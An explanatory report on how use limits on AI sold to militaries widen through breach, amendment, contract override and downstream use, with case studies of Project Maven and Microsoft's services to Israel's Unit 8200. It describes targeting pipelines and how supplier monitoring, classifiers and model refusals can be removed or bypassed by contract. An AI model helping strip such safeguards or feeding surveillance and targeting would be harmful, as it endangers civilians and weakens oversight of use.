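# How limits on permitted use widen after AI is sold to militaries and governments

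## Permitted-use limits and the ways a use can widen

A permitted-use limit is a condition on the purposes for which a customer may use a product. Suppliers of artificial intelligence set such limits when they sell to armed forces, intelligence services, police and civilian agencies, much as they do for private customers. Some limits list permitted-use categories, which are classes of allowed purposes. For example, a contract may allow only translation or logistics. Other limits list forbidden uses, usually in a published acceptable use policy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids their use to incite violence or to design weapons. However, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), press reports say Claude was used in the January 2026 US operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

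It is often hard to tell from the product alone whether a customer has broken such a limit. Translating a phone call is the same task whether the reader works in disaster relief or picks targets for an air force. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military systems, observes that a system by itself rarely indicates whether a use is permissible, and that context and the limits on its use usually matter far more. Applying a limit on the customer's purpose therefore depends on facts outside the software, which the supplier often cannot obtain.

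### How a limit reaches the customer

In the simplest arrangement, the supplier contracts directly with the agency, and the acceptable use policy is part of the contract. In the United States, how firmly the policy binds the agency depends on how the agency buys. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, compares the routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts, the supplier's standard terms are the starting point, and the supplier need not give the government wider rights than other customers get. When AI is added to an existing office-software licence, that licence governs it, and changing the terms means renegotiating the whole deal. An agency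 that orders from the catalogue of the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates master contracts for the rest of the government, gets the terms GSA agreed. Agencies can also negotiate tailored terms from scratch, but that takes longer, and they tend to avoid it for fast-moving AI purchases.

Many models reach the government through an integrator, a contractor that builds another company's model into its own system and sells the result. This involves at least two contracts, one between the developer and the integrator and one between the integrator and the agency. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that the developer's own agreement with the government may then not fully determine how soldiers use the model in the field. Anthropic, for example, had an agreement with the Pentagon, while Claude ran on classified networks inside a system from the contractor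 Palantir.

Resellers create the same gap at a smaller scale. *GSA's New AI Clause*, by the law firm Baker Botts, gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Its only agreement with the company whose model it uses is a click-through agreement that it cannot negotiate. Government contracting has a routine for passing terms down from contractors to subcontractors. The Department of Defense's *Other Transactions Guide* (2023) advises officials to consider which terms a contractor should impose on its subcontractors, and mentions audits, security and intellectual property. A developer's use limit has to pass up from the subcontractor to the government, and it reaches the government only if each contract in between repeats it.

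### From function creep to scope drift

The older literature calls the widening of a technology's use function creep. Hundreds of publications a year use the phrase, usually as a criticism, but the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops found that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. His paper *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to reasonable dispute. The system has to end up doing something different in kind, not just more of the same. In an earlier version of the paper, Koops wrote that creep differs from innovation because people worry both about the change and about the failure to acknowledge it as a change that needs discussion.

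Uses often widen openly, however, and can end up far from the original purpose. Eurodac, the European Union's biometric database, began as a tool of asylum policy. Jacob (2025), in *Managing migration through data*, describes how reforms adopted in 2024 will make it central to EU migration management, with data on a much wider range of people.

Arif Kornweitz, who studies AI and humanitarian ethics, raises a more basic objection in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*. He argues that companies build face recognition and similar systems to be repurposed, so calling this "creep" presents a normal outcome as an accident. The essay's main example involves no new function, but the mere possibility of another use put people in danger. When the World Food Programme announced a logistics partnership with Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared retribution from the Assad government, which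 might suspect them of passing data to American agencies. The programme said that Palantir had no access to personal data.

Kornweitz has a point about general-purpose models, since a model that can translate, summarise and write code has no single "proper activity" to depart from. A contract can fill that gap by recording what the parties said the product was for when they signed. Scope drift occurs when actual use widens beyond the purposes first stated, even if everybody noticed the change or the software stayed the same.

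### One licence, four forms of drift

In a hypothetical case, a company licenses a speech-translation model to a defence ministry for translation and transcription. The licence includes the company's acceptable use policy, which forbids surveillance of individuals and any use for targeting (finding, selecting and ranking people or objects to attack). Two years later, a passage from one of the model's transcripts appears in a target file, the dossier an officer consults before approving a strike on a particular man. The passage could have got there in four ways.

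An intelligence unit may have ignored the terms when it fed a year of intercepted calls into the model and asked which speakers sounded like members of an armed group. In that case, the policy still forbade the use, so the drift is a breach. The company has a legal grievance if it finds out.

Alternatively, the terms changed. At renewal, the ministry asked the company to drop the ban on targeting, and the company agreed because it wanted to keep the account. The company could also have rewritten its public policy for all customers without being asked. Either change is an amendment, which the company's own staff could have prevented, and it permits the same request that was a breach last year.

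An override cancels a policy's effect without changing its text. Suppose the ministry's purchasing rules rank above any supplier's terms and allow "any lawful use", which lets the customer do whatever the law permits. The ban on targeting stays on the company's website but no longer binds the ministry. GSA drafted a similar clause for US agencies in March 2026. According to Baker Botts, the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and ranked above conflicting commercial terms. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that GSA retreated from this sweeping licence in the version it released for comment in June.

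Milder overrides are already routine. Under GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026), its standard clause for commercial purchases, the supplier's licence terms come fourth in the order of precedence. After the award, the supplier can change those terms unilaterally only if the change is not material, and any change to the government's rights is material. If a company tightens its acceptable use policy during such a contract, the new limits do not bind the agency unless the agency also signs.

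The last possibility is downstream use, in which each use stays within its category but its output feeds another system with a different purpose. The ministry's translation unit only translated. It saved the transcripts in a shared database, a program from a different company searched that database for names and telephone numbers, and an analyst copied a sentence from the results into the file. The definition of creep in *Function creep and privacy*, a Dutch government research publication, covers linking a system or its data to another system with a different function. Existing products make this easy. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which processes the language of intercepted communications alongside image recognition and lets users question the combined data in plain English. They discuss this kind of intelligence processing separately from systems that nominate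 targets, but a single export can move a transcript from one to the other.

Whether downstream use is also a breach depends on how the policy is worded. A policy that forbids customers to select targets with the model covers only what the model does. A ban on use "in support of" targeting would cover the transcript as well. The broader wording gives the company a stronger claim but does not help it learn where the transcript went. One form of widening can also follow another, as when a supplier discovers a breach and settles the matter by amending the terms.

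### What each safeguard has to observe

A contract term works only if somebody learns what the customer did, compares it with the wording and is willing to complain. In the invented case, the decisive fact is what the ministry did with a transcript, and the ministry may be the only party that knows. Drafting still matters, and Washington Technology reports Tillipman's distinction between the scope of a restriction and its enforceability. A clause that repeats existing law forbids nothing new, but it gives the supplier a claim for breach of its own agreement, whereas the supplier generally could not have sued over other people's constitutional rights.

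Audit rights could supply some of the missing knowledge. GSA lets suppliers keep them at their own expense, and discrepancies may lead to a charge, which the agency can dispute. This is a sensible way to find out whether an agency has installed software on more machines than it paid for, but it does little to help a supplier learn why someone requested a translation.

Technical gating means limits that the system itself enforces, such as access controls, disabled accounts, location limits or filters. These limits depend on what a machine can register, such as who has logged in, from where, and what kind of request they sent. The translation company could lock out the intelligence unit if it knew which accounts belonged to the unit, but it could not distinguish two requests from the same permitted account. Kornweitz discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Stefano Fantin and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou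 to make police analytics pause when a new use looks incompatible with the original purpose, until a human clears it. Kornweitz objects that a pause can hurt people, for instance those who need the system to process their documents. The proposal also has a practical difficulty, because the system needs some sign that the purpose has changed before it can pause.

Monitoring depends on what the supplier can observe of the customer's use. The supplier may read logs or run a classifier, a separate program that flags or blocks requests or outputs that look prohibited. This is easiest when the model runs on the supplier's own cloud. It becomes much harder once the customer holds a copy on its own machines, and on a classified network the supplier also needs staff with security clearances. Even complete logs cover only the model's inputs and outputs, so the translation company could see every transcript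 but not the target file.

A model's trained refusals are based on even less information, because the model has only the words of the request and whatever context the customer chooses to provide. Its ability to judge purpose from that text is severely limited. It might well decline to pick out suspected fighters from a year of phone calls, but it has no reason to decline to translate one call. An override can also extend to technical means such as refusal. Tillipman notes that the GSA draft would have prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses on the basis of a supplier's discretionary policies.

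### A supplier's remedies against the US government

A company can often suspend a private customer's account the same day it catches the customer misusing its model, but if the customer is a federal agency, the company usually has to keep the service running until the dispute is resolved. Under the Contract Disputes Act, which covers ordinary procurement contracts, the supplier takes its claim to the contracting officer, who administers the contract, and can appeal if the officer rejects it. In the meantime, the standard disputes clause obliges the supplier to "proceed diligently with performance", as the lawyer Roland Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*.

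The clause has two versions, and the difference between them could matter for a use limit. The basic version requires the supplier to keep working during disputes that arise *under* the contract. Alternate I adds disputes that merely *relate to* the contract, which Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) describes as matters for which no contract term provides a remedy. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *33.215 Contract clauses* (2026) prescribes Alternate I when an agency determines under its procedures that continued performance is necessary. If a supplier complained that a ministry had used a translation model for targeting, and the contract provided no remedy for that, the dispute would seem to relate to the contract rather than arise under it. The supplier might have an argument for stopping work under the basic clause, but not under Alternate I.

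The argument is weaker still for purchases on GSA's terms. GSA bars the supplier from revoking or suspending the government's rights except as the contract allows, even when the supplier believes the agency is in breach, and permits injunctions against the government only where a statute explicitly provides for them. Tillipman writes that a successful supplier usually gets money, months or years after the contested use. Money doesn't address most companies' objections to targeting, which aren't about pay.

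Contractors also face commercial pressure. Contracting officers file a performance report on each contractor at least once a year, which officials consult when awarding new work. Trope argues that a company that stopped work in protest would damage its record and its chances of later contracts. The details of these rules may change soon because the government has begun rewriting the entire Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

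Other transaction agreements are flexible contracts that fall outside the FAR and cover research, prototypes and follow-on production. The Pentagon uses them partly to attract companies that avoid ordinary government contracting. According to MITRE's *DoW Other Transactions*, a March 2025 memorandum made them a default way to buy under the department's software programme. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each received one in 2025, worth up to $200 million.

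The Contract Disputes Act does not apply to these agreements, so there is no statutory procedure for resolving disputes. The Department of Defense leaves disputes, termination and remedies to negotiation. A supplier could negotiate the right to suspend service as soon as it detects a forbidden use, which ordinary contracts seldom allow, but a supplier that does not do so has no default rule to rely on. The department's guide suggests reasons why a company might want a right to terminate, including poor commercial prospects and slow government decisions, but not misuse of the product. The guide also advises officials to consider whether the government should be able to change terms without the company's consent and, if so, how to settle compensation. If a prototype leads to a production contract under the FAR, the Contract Disputes Act applies to that contract.

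Termination is in some ways the clumsiest remedy, though it looks like the strongest. It withdraws the whole product, including uses nobody objects to, and by the time a supplier invokes it, the forbidden use has already taken place. Tillipman sees this as one reason procurement cannot replace public law.

### How cases come to light

Official records reveal very little about government AI contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) reported that the federal spending website listed only one contract with Anthropic, a State Department award of $18,960, although the Pentagon had awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Contractor performance reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Google's contract for Project Maven, an early Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, is not public, and OpenAI has published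 only excerpts of its Pentagon agreement. However, prototype and production agreements worth more than $5 million must give the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, access to records.

Outsiders therefore rely on leaks, staff protests, lawsuits and what suppliers choose to disclose. The public learned of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon first through press reports and then through court filings.

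The documented cases over-represent failures. They tend to surface when an insider objects and has documents, or when the supplier and customer quarrel in public. Nobody has a reason to leak when a customer keeps to its terms, and the few people who know that a filter blocked a forbidden request on a classified network are not free to talk about it. So the known cases can show how limits fail, but not how often. Some kinds of widening are also easier to document than others. When a supplier amends a public policy, reporters can compare the old and new versions, and a breach may anger the supplier. With downstream use, there may be no one who knows both the licence terms and how the output was used, since the translation company never sees the target file and the analyst has probably never read the licence. Downstream use is therefore likely to be more common than the number of documented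 cases suggests.

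## Project Maven: from sorting drone video to target selection

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for finding objects in drone video. It has since produced the Maven Smart System, a platform on which US officers pick out targets, choose weapons and order strikes. Google supplied some of the first software, called it non-offensive, and left after its staff protested. The Pentagon keeps the programme's budget secret, according to Lawfare, and reporters have been unable to get its records through freedom-of-information requests since shortly after Google's role became known. Accounts of the programme's history therefore rely on a few official memos, leaked Google emails and interviews with people who worked on it.

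### What the Pentagon asked for in 2017

US drones were filming far more video than analysts could watch. On 26 April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, set up a small team to automate part of the job, starting with the campaign against Islamic State. In his founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he told the team to begin with algorithms for "object detection, classification, and alerts". If these succeeded, the team would bring similar technology to other areas of defence intelligence. Work did not mention targeting or weapons in the memo.

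For this kind of detection, people first label objects in old footage. An algorithm learns from these examples and marks similar objects in new footage, and an analyst checks the marks. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the team, said it would focus on 38 classes of object at first. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, an official news report on his talk, he added that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". But he was already thinking about weapons, since he also said that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

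### Google's contract and the word "non-offensive"

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, the programme's integrator. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes a member of Google's defence sales team, who put the company's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected the programme's budget to grow to $250 million a year. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Neither side could issue a press release without the other's consent, and the sales team understood that the Pentagon would not mention Google without the company's approval. An internal work plan limited the first phase to detecting, classifying and, to some extent, tracking objects, but Google's engineers were already considering "more challenging use-cases"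 that the customer had raised.

Conger and Cameron revealed the contract in March 2018 in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. The spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review, and is ...".

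Google did not define "non-offensive". The word could describe the software, which drew boxes on images and did not choose whom to attack. It could also mean that the Pentagon had agreed not to use the results in attacks, which would have limited the software's use. Nobody has published the contract, and a year later The Intercept (2019) was still asking whether the work had been meant for lethal purposes. Human review does not rule out offensive use, because an analyst who confirms that a box contains a truck can pass its position to the people planning a strike.

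Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, thought the public misunderstood the project. In an interview excerpted by CNAS (2018), he argued that drones spend most of their time on surveillance, following people and mapping terrorist networks, and that Maven helped people make sense of the footage. This fairly describes the analysts' daily work, but armed forces also use maps of terrorist networks to decide whom to attack. According to eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images* (2018), unnamed sources had told The Intercept that the technology would help analysts better target bombing strikes on Islamic State.

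In a June 2018 post on Google's blog, Greene described the contract as "low-res object identification" intended mainly to save lives. She conceded that the company could not control all downstream uses of its technology.

### The staff protest and the 2018 principles

By then thousands of employees had signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and to promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology" (letter printed in IT-Online, 2018). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google introduces 'Artificial Intelligence principles' that prohibit its use in weapons* (2018) puts the signatures at over 4,000, and about a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June, Google said it would let the contract expire in March 2019. It did not stop work early. Greene's explanation was that Google Cloud "honors its contracts".

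On 7 June Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, anything else whose main purpose or use is to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The company said it would keep working with armed forces in areas including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

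These principles did not clearly rule out another Maven. An object detector's principal purpose is to analyse video, and Google could have argued that a human analyst stood between the software and any injury. The surveillance clause was just as unclear. Peter Asaro, a professor at The New School who had co-written an open letter against the contract, pointed out that states dispute the norms on espionage and drone surveillance. Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons* quotes his view that whether the principles excluded Maven depended on how one interpreted them.

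### What Google's exit changed

Project Maven continued after Google left, and Google remained partly involved. Kent Walker, a senior vice president at Google, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept (2019) that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new company. Walker did not name it, but The Intercept reported that Maven now had links to Anduril, a defence start-up.

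The way the Pentagon bought the software made any one supplier easy to replace. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, based her history of the programme on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors. She found that ECS worked in 90-day cycles, added and dropped companies as needed, and sometimes gave several the same task. At least 21 companies took part, including Amazon's cloud division, Microsoft and IBM. Palantir, a data-analysis company, supplied the main user interface and the workflow software, and the Pentagon eventually made it a lead contractor alongside ECS.

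Google's exit had more effect on the terms of the relationship. Google had said publicly that its software was for non-offensive uses. Palantir, however, lists "target management" among the basic capabilities of the Maven Smart System, so the Pentagon stays within the product's stated purpose when it uses the system to find targets.

### The turn to artillery in 2020

The Maven Smart System dates from late 2020, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Maven Smart System*. It grew out of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the 18th Airborne Corps, an army formation that deploys at short notice. The first exercise already went beyond sorting video. General John Cogbill told a 2024 conference that Scarlet Dragon was initially "just a fires exercise", or practice with artillery and other weapons (MeriTalk, 2024). The software searched surveillance data for potential targets,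 and soldiers passed them digitally to a unit that could fire on them.

This was also a change of direction inside the Pentagon. The army had first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Maven. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations, and found allies in the corps's commander, General Michael Kurilla, and its artillery specialist, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan. Probasco's interviewees described friction between intelligence and artillery staff, partly because money meant for intelligence analysis now went to the artillery.

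In October 2021 other services connected their own equipment to the system, and the Space Force joined in February 2023. The system could restrict what each user saw by role and clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude has since provided the system's language-model functions.

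### How the system works now

Planning a strike with the Maven Smart System starts with gathering data. Systems of this kind typically take in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, connected 179 data sources to Maven in 2024.

The next step, detection, is still close to the original assignment. Computer-vision models look for objects such as launchers, artillery pieces and ships, and put a yellow box around each potential target. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes how, after a satellite pass, the detections appear live in the system for the whole staff, including the artillery's own intelligence officer. The artillery no longer has to wait for a separate report from the intelligence staff.

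The platform then places the detections on one map with information from other sensors and the positions of friendly forces and civilians, a step called fusion. Previously, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes carried printouts between them. Language models let users question the combined data in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

From there a user can nominate a target, or propose it for attack. Staff confirm each target's identity and location, remove those they may not lawfully strike, and rank the rest by priority. An algorithm suggests aircraft or other weapons for each target and ranks these options by time to strike, distance and fuel. The date this ranking function was introduced is not public, but Palantir and the Pentagon have both shown it in demonstrations.

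A person has to approve the strike. By 2024 the software could send a request up the chain of command for approval, and users can now order the strike and watch its results on the same screen. In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said identifying a target, planning a response and "actioning" it had previously taken eight or nine systems.

How well the human check works depends on how much time people have and how accurate the detections are. According to Probasco, the corps used about 20 people to match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders wanted to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, which would give each of 20 people 72 seconds per decision if the work were spread evenly. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites reports that in 2024 Maven's algorithms correctly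 identified a tank about 60 percent of the time in good weather and 30 percent in snow. Some soldiers switched algorithms off when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but gives no error rates.

The Pentagon has also planned to remove people from some earlier steps. In March 2026, Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that by June Maven would start sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence that no human had handled. The plan covered intelligence reports, not launching weapons. But Google had cited human review of the images in 2018 when it called the work non-offensive.

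### Users, money and the 2026 decision

The Maven Smart System had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, about four times as many as in March 2024. CSIS estimates roughly 80,000 users in 2026, but it extrapolated that figure from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. The 2024 contract initially covered five of the US military's combatant commands, and by March 2026 every command used the system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

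Reports about Maven's funding are less reliable. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* puts investment in the platform at $13 billion, up from $480 million in 2024. The article's text does not support this, because the larger amounts cover much more than Maven.

| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $480 million | Ceiling of Palantir's five-year contract for Maven |
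| May 2025 | Nearly $1.3 billion | Raised ceiling of that contract, through 2029 |
| July 2025 | Up to $10 billion | Army-wide agreement that consolidated 75 Palantir contracts |
| Fiscal year 2026 | $13.4 billion | AI and autonomy across the Pentagon, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones |
| Fiscal year 2027 | $2.3 billion requested | Maven Smart System and another platform, the Joint Fires Network |

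The ceiling for Maven therefore rose less than threefold, not 27-fold. A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may spend under a contract, and actual spending can be much lower. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* lists a further award of roughly $100 million in late 2024, which makes little difference to this comparison. The 2027 request suggests a steep increase, but the public figure does not separate Maven from the other platform.

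On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the system a programme of record by the end of September. A programme of record has its own line in the defence budget and a place in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan. Feinberg also moved responsibility for the system from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery, to the Pentagon's AI office. He wanted AI-assisted decisions to be the "cornerstone" of a wider plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons.

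DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) quotes a former senior defence official as saying that a platform for sharing intelligence and one for commanding forces are "two fundamentally different things". The official worried that the military might start to run targeting from the system instead of having it suggest targets for people to review. Stanley's description of a single system from detection to strike suggests that the military was largely running targeting from it by then, but not that people had stopped reviewing targets.

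### Was targeting the plan all along?

There is good evidence that people in the programme expected from early on that their work would support strikes. The journalist Katrina Manson conducted more than 200 interviews with insiders and opponents for a 2026 book on Maven. In an interview with The Verge, copied by TechYes, she said her reporting contradicted Google's description. When she asked one participant whether the project was meant to support offensive strikes, he answered "yeah, of course". Cukor's interest in joining intelligence to operations also predates Maven. He had drafted papers on it before he came to the Pentagon in 2016.

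However, Manson told The Wire China that for several years the word "targeting" did not come up even in internal discussions. Intelligence officials had also made plans for the money and lost it, and the friction Probasco describes is hard to explain if everyone had agreed on an artillery system from the start.

Most likely, Maven's leaders always meant detections to help people plan strikes, but had not yet decided on a system that would propose targets, rank weapons and transmit orders. Only Google described that role narrowly. The later functions count as scope drift because they went beyond the purpose stated in 2017, which was to analyse video for intelligence. They were not a breach, since no published term forbade them and Work's memo had announced that the first algorithms were only a beginning. Google's part fits downstream use better, because its software could keep flagging objects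 exactly as described while others used the results to plan attacks.

After 2018, almost everyone who could have stopped the expansion was in government. Pentagon leaders chose what to fund, corps commanders chose what to build, and Congress could have attached conditions to the money. A supplier could refuse to write a particular function, but ECS could give the task to another company.

### Google returns to military AI

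Google dropped its list of forbidden applications on 4 February 2025, an amendment that needed no customer's consent. In Google's post *Responsible AI*, executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. The revised principles require the company to weigh whether benefits substantially outweigh risks and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Fortune (2025) noted that the post did not mention that Google had removed its promises on weapons and surveillance.

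In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, and the number later grew to around 1,000, but management did not change its position. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons why staff had less influence than in 2018. Layoffs had weakened their position, and a former employee who had resigned over Maven said Google had since shut down many of the internal mailing lists that staff had used to organise. Competitors had also accepted similar terms, so Google could argue that refusing would put it at a disadvantage.

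The agreement states that the technology "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, added that Google has to remove any technical safeguard that stops the government from doing something lawful.

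## Microsoft and the Israeli military: translation and storage used for surveillance

Microsoft's terms for the Israeli military were public, whereas Google never published a term that would have kept the Pentagon from using Maven's detections in strikes. Microsoft says its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, but Israel's signals-intelligence agency, Unit 8200, reportedly stored recordings of millions of Palestinian phone calls in the company's cloud from 2022. Microsoft reviewed its work for the military in early 2025 and found no breach. It cut off some of the unit's services that September, after journalists published details that the first review had missed.

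### What Microsoft sold and on what terms

Microsoft sells Israel's Ministry of Defense software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including language translation. The cloud services run on Azure, where customers rent storage and computing power in Microsoft's data centres. The military also buys OpenAI's models through Azure. OpenAI lifted its general ban on military use in early 2024.

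In May 2025, Microsoft described its dealings with Israel's defense ministry as "a standard commercial relationship" (Microsoft, 2025). The ministry had to follow the same acceptable use policy and AI code of conduct as any other customer. These documents require human oversight and access controls, and they forbid use "in any manner that inflicts harm on individuals or organizations". Microsoft did not mention any categories of permitted use, so the ministry could apparently store or translate whatever it liked as long as it avoided the forbidden uses.

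A ban on harm is hard to apply to an army, whose work includes harming enemy fighters. A senior Microsoft source quoted in The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* said the company had told Israeli defence officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. That would be a much clearer limit, but the account comes from one anonymous source.

Microsoft knew much about who was using the services. The Associated Press saw a document on a three-year, $133 million contract from 2021 that made Israel's defense ministry Microsoft's second-largest military customer, after the United States. The military held at least 635 subscriptions. Many were named after units or bases, and some had "8200" in the name. At least nine Microsoft employees in Israel worked on the account, including a senior executive who had served in Unit 8200 for 14 years.

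For a few weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Microsoft also gave the Israeli government special access to its technology to help rescue hostages. It considered each request individually, approving some and refusing others. Microsoft has not described a similar approval step for the ordinary subscriptions.

### From a phone call to a target list

Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025), in *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, traced how Microsoft's services fed into targeting, relying mainly on an Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems. According to him, the military uses Azure to compile phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance. Software transcribes and translates the speech. He then searches the text for terms or patterns, for example to find one conversation in a 50-page document or a passage in which somebody gives directions.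 The military can check the results against its own targeting systems to work out a location, or start from those systems and look for matching conversations.

Israel built the targeting systems itself. Gospel suggests targets for strikes. Lavender scores each person from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant, based partly on intercepted calls. A wrong transcript could therefore make someone more likely to be put on a target list, even though Microsoft's software was not used to choose targets.

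In March 2024, the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI artificial intelligence was nearly 200 times as high as in the week before the October attack. By July 2024, the military had doubled the data it kept on Microsoft's servers, to more than 13.6 petabytes (13,600 terabytes). These figures come from internal company data, which also showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools. The data are good evidence of the growth, but they do not identify which OpenAI models the military used, and the link to targeting comes from the officers' accounts.

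One intelligence officer told the Associated Press that he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. The Arabic word for the grip on the launch tube of a rocket-propelled grenade is also the word for "payment". In one case the software confused the two, and the person checking the translation did not notice at first, but the officer happened to be there and caught the error. He said that people who had only talked about payments could otherwise have ended up on target lists.

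He described another near-miss, unrelated to translation. Several people's profiles contained a spreadsheet titled "finals" with at least 1,000 names, and it was the only incriminating material in their files. It turned out to be a list of students sitting school exams.

The military replied that an Arabic-speaking officer has to review any translated call used to identify a target. It also said that analysts independently examine proposed targets with senior officers, and that AI produces targets faster "but not at the expense of accuracy". It declined to answer detailed questions about American companies' products. In the "payment" case, the required check took place but failed at first, though one case cannot show how often this happens. Reviewers also have to take an extra step to hear the original audio or see the transcript. Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer, said that up to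 20 people used to need a day or more to approve a single strike, and that the military now approves hundreds a week.

This fits the pattern of downstream use, since Microsoft's tools translated and searched intelligence, and an Israeli system turned the results into suggestions for attack. Whether the practice also broke Microsoft's terms depends on whether the ban on harm "in any manner" covers translating a call that later helps someone choose a target. Microsoft has not said how it interprets the ban. According to an Associated Press report in Fortune, the company declined to answer written questions about how its models helped the military translate and sort intelligence for selecting targets.

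### Unit 8200's archive of calls

The breach Microsoft eventually acted on concerned storage. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian published an investigation with +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. It drew on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 people from the company and Israeli military intelligence.

According to The Guardian, Unit 8200's commander at the time, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, near Seattle in late 2021. The unit wanted to record the phone calls of an entire population, but its own servers lacked the space and computing power. It planned to move up to 70 percent of its data, some of it top secret, into a separate, customised part of Azure. Microsoft and Unit 8200 engineers worked together almost daily on the extra security this required.

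The archive began operating in 2022. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* explains that until then, the unit could store only the calls of tens of thousands of people it had already classed as suspects. With Azure it could keep the calls of millions of people, usually for about a month but longer when needed. An officer who became interested in someone could then listen to calls that person had made before anyone suspected them.

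By July 2025 the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Azure servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Smaller amounts were in Ireland and Israel. The leaked files do not show how much of this data belonged to Unit 8200. The Associated Press gave a higher figure of 13,600 terabytes for the previous year, but the 2025 figure covers only the Netherlands, so the difference does not mean that the military had deleted anything.

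Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped to prepare airstrikes in Gaza. One of them said officers would examine the calls of people nearby before a strike on someone in a crowded area. In the West Bank, where the project started, the military used the recordings to support arrests. One source said that when there wasn't a good enough reason to arrest someone, "that's where they find the excuse". Several others insisted the system had prevented attacks on Israelis, but it gave no warning of the Hamas attack in 2023.

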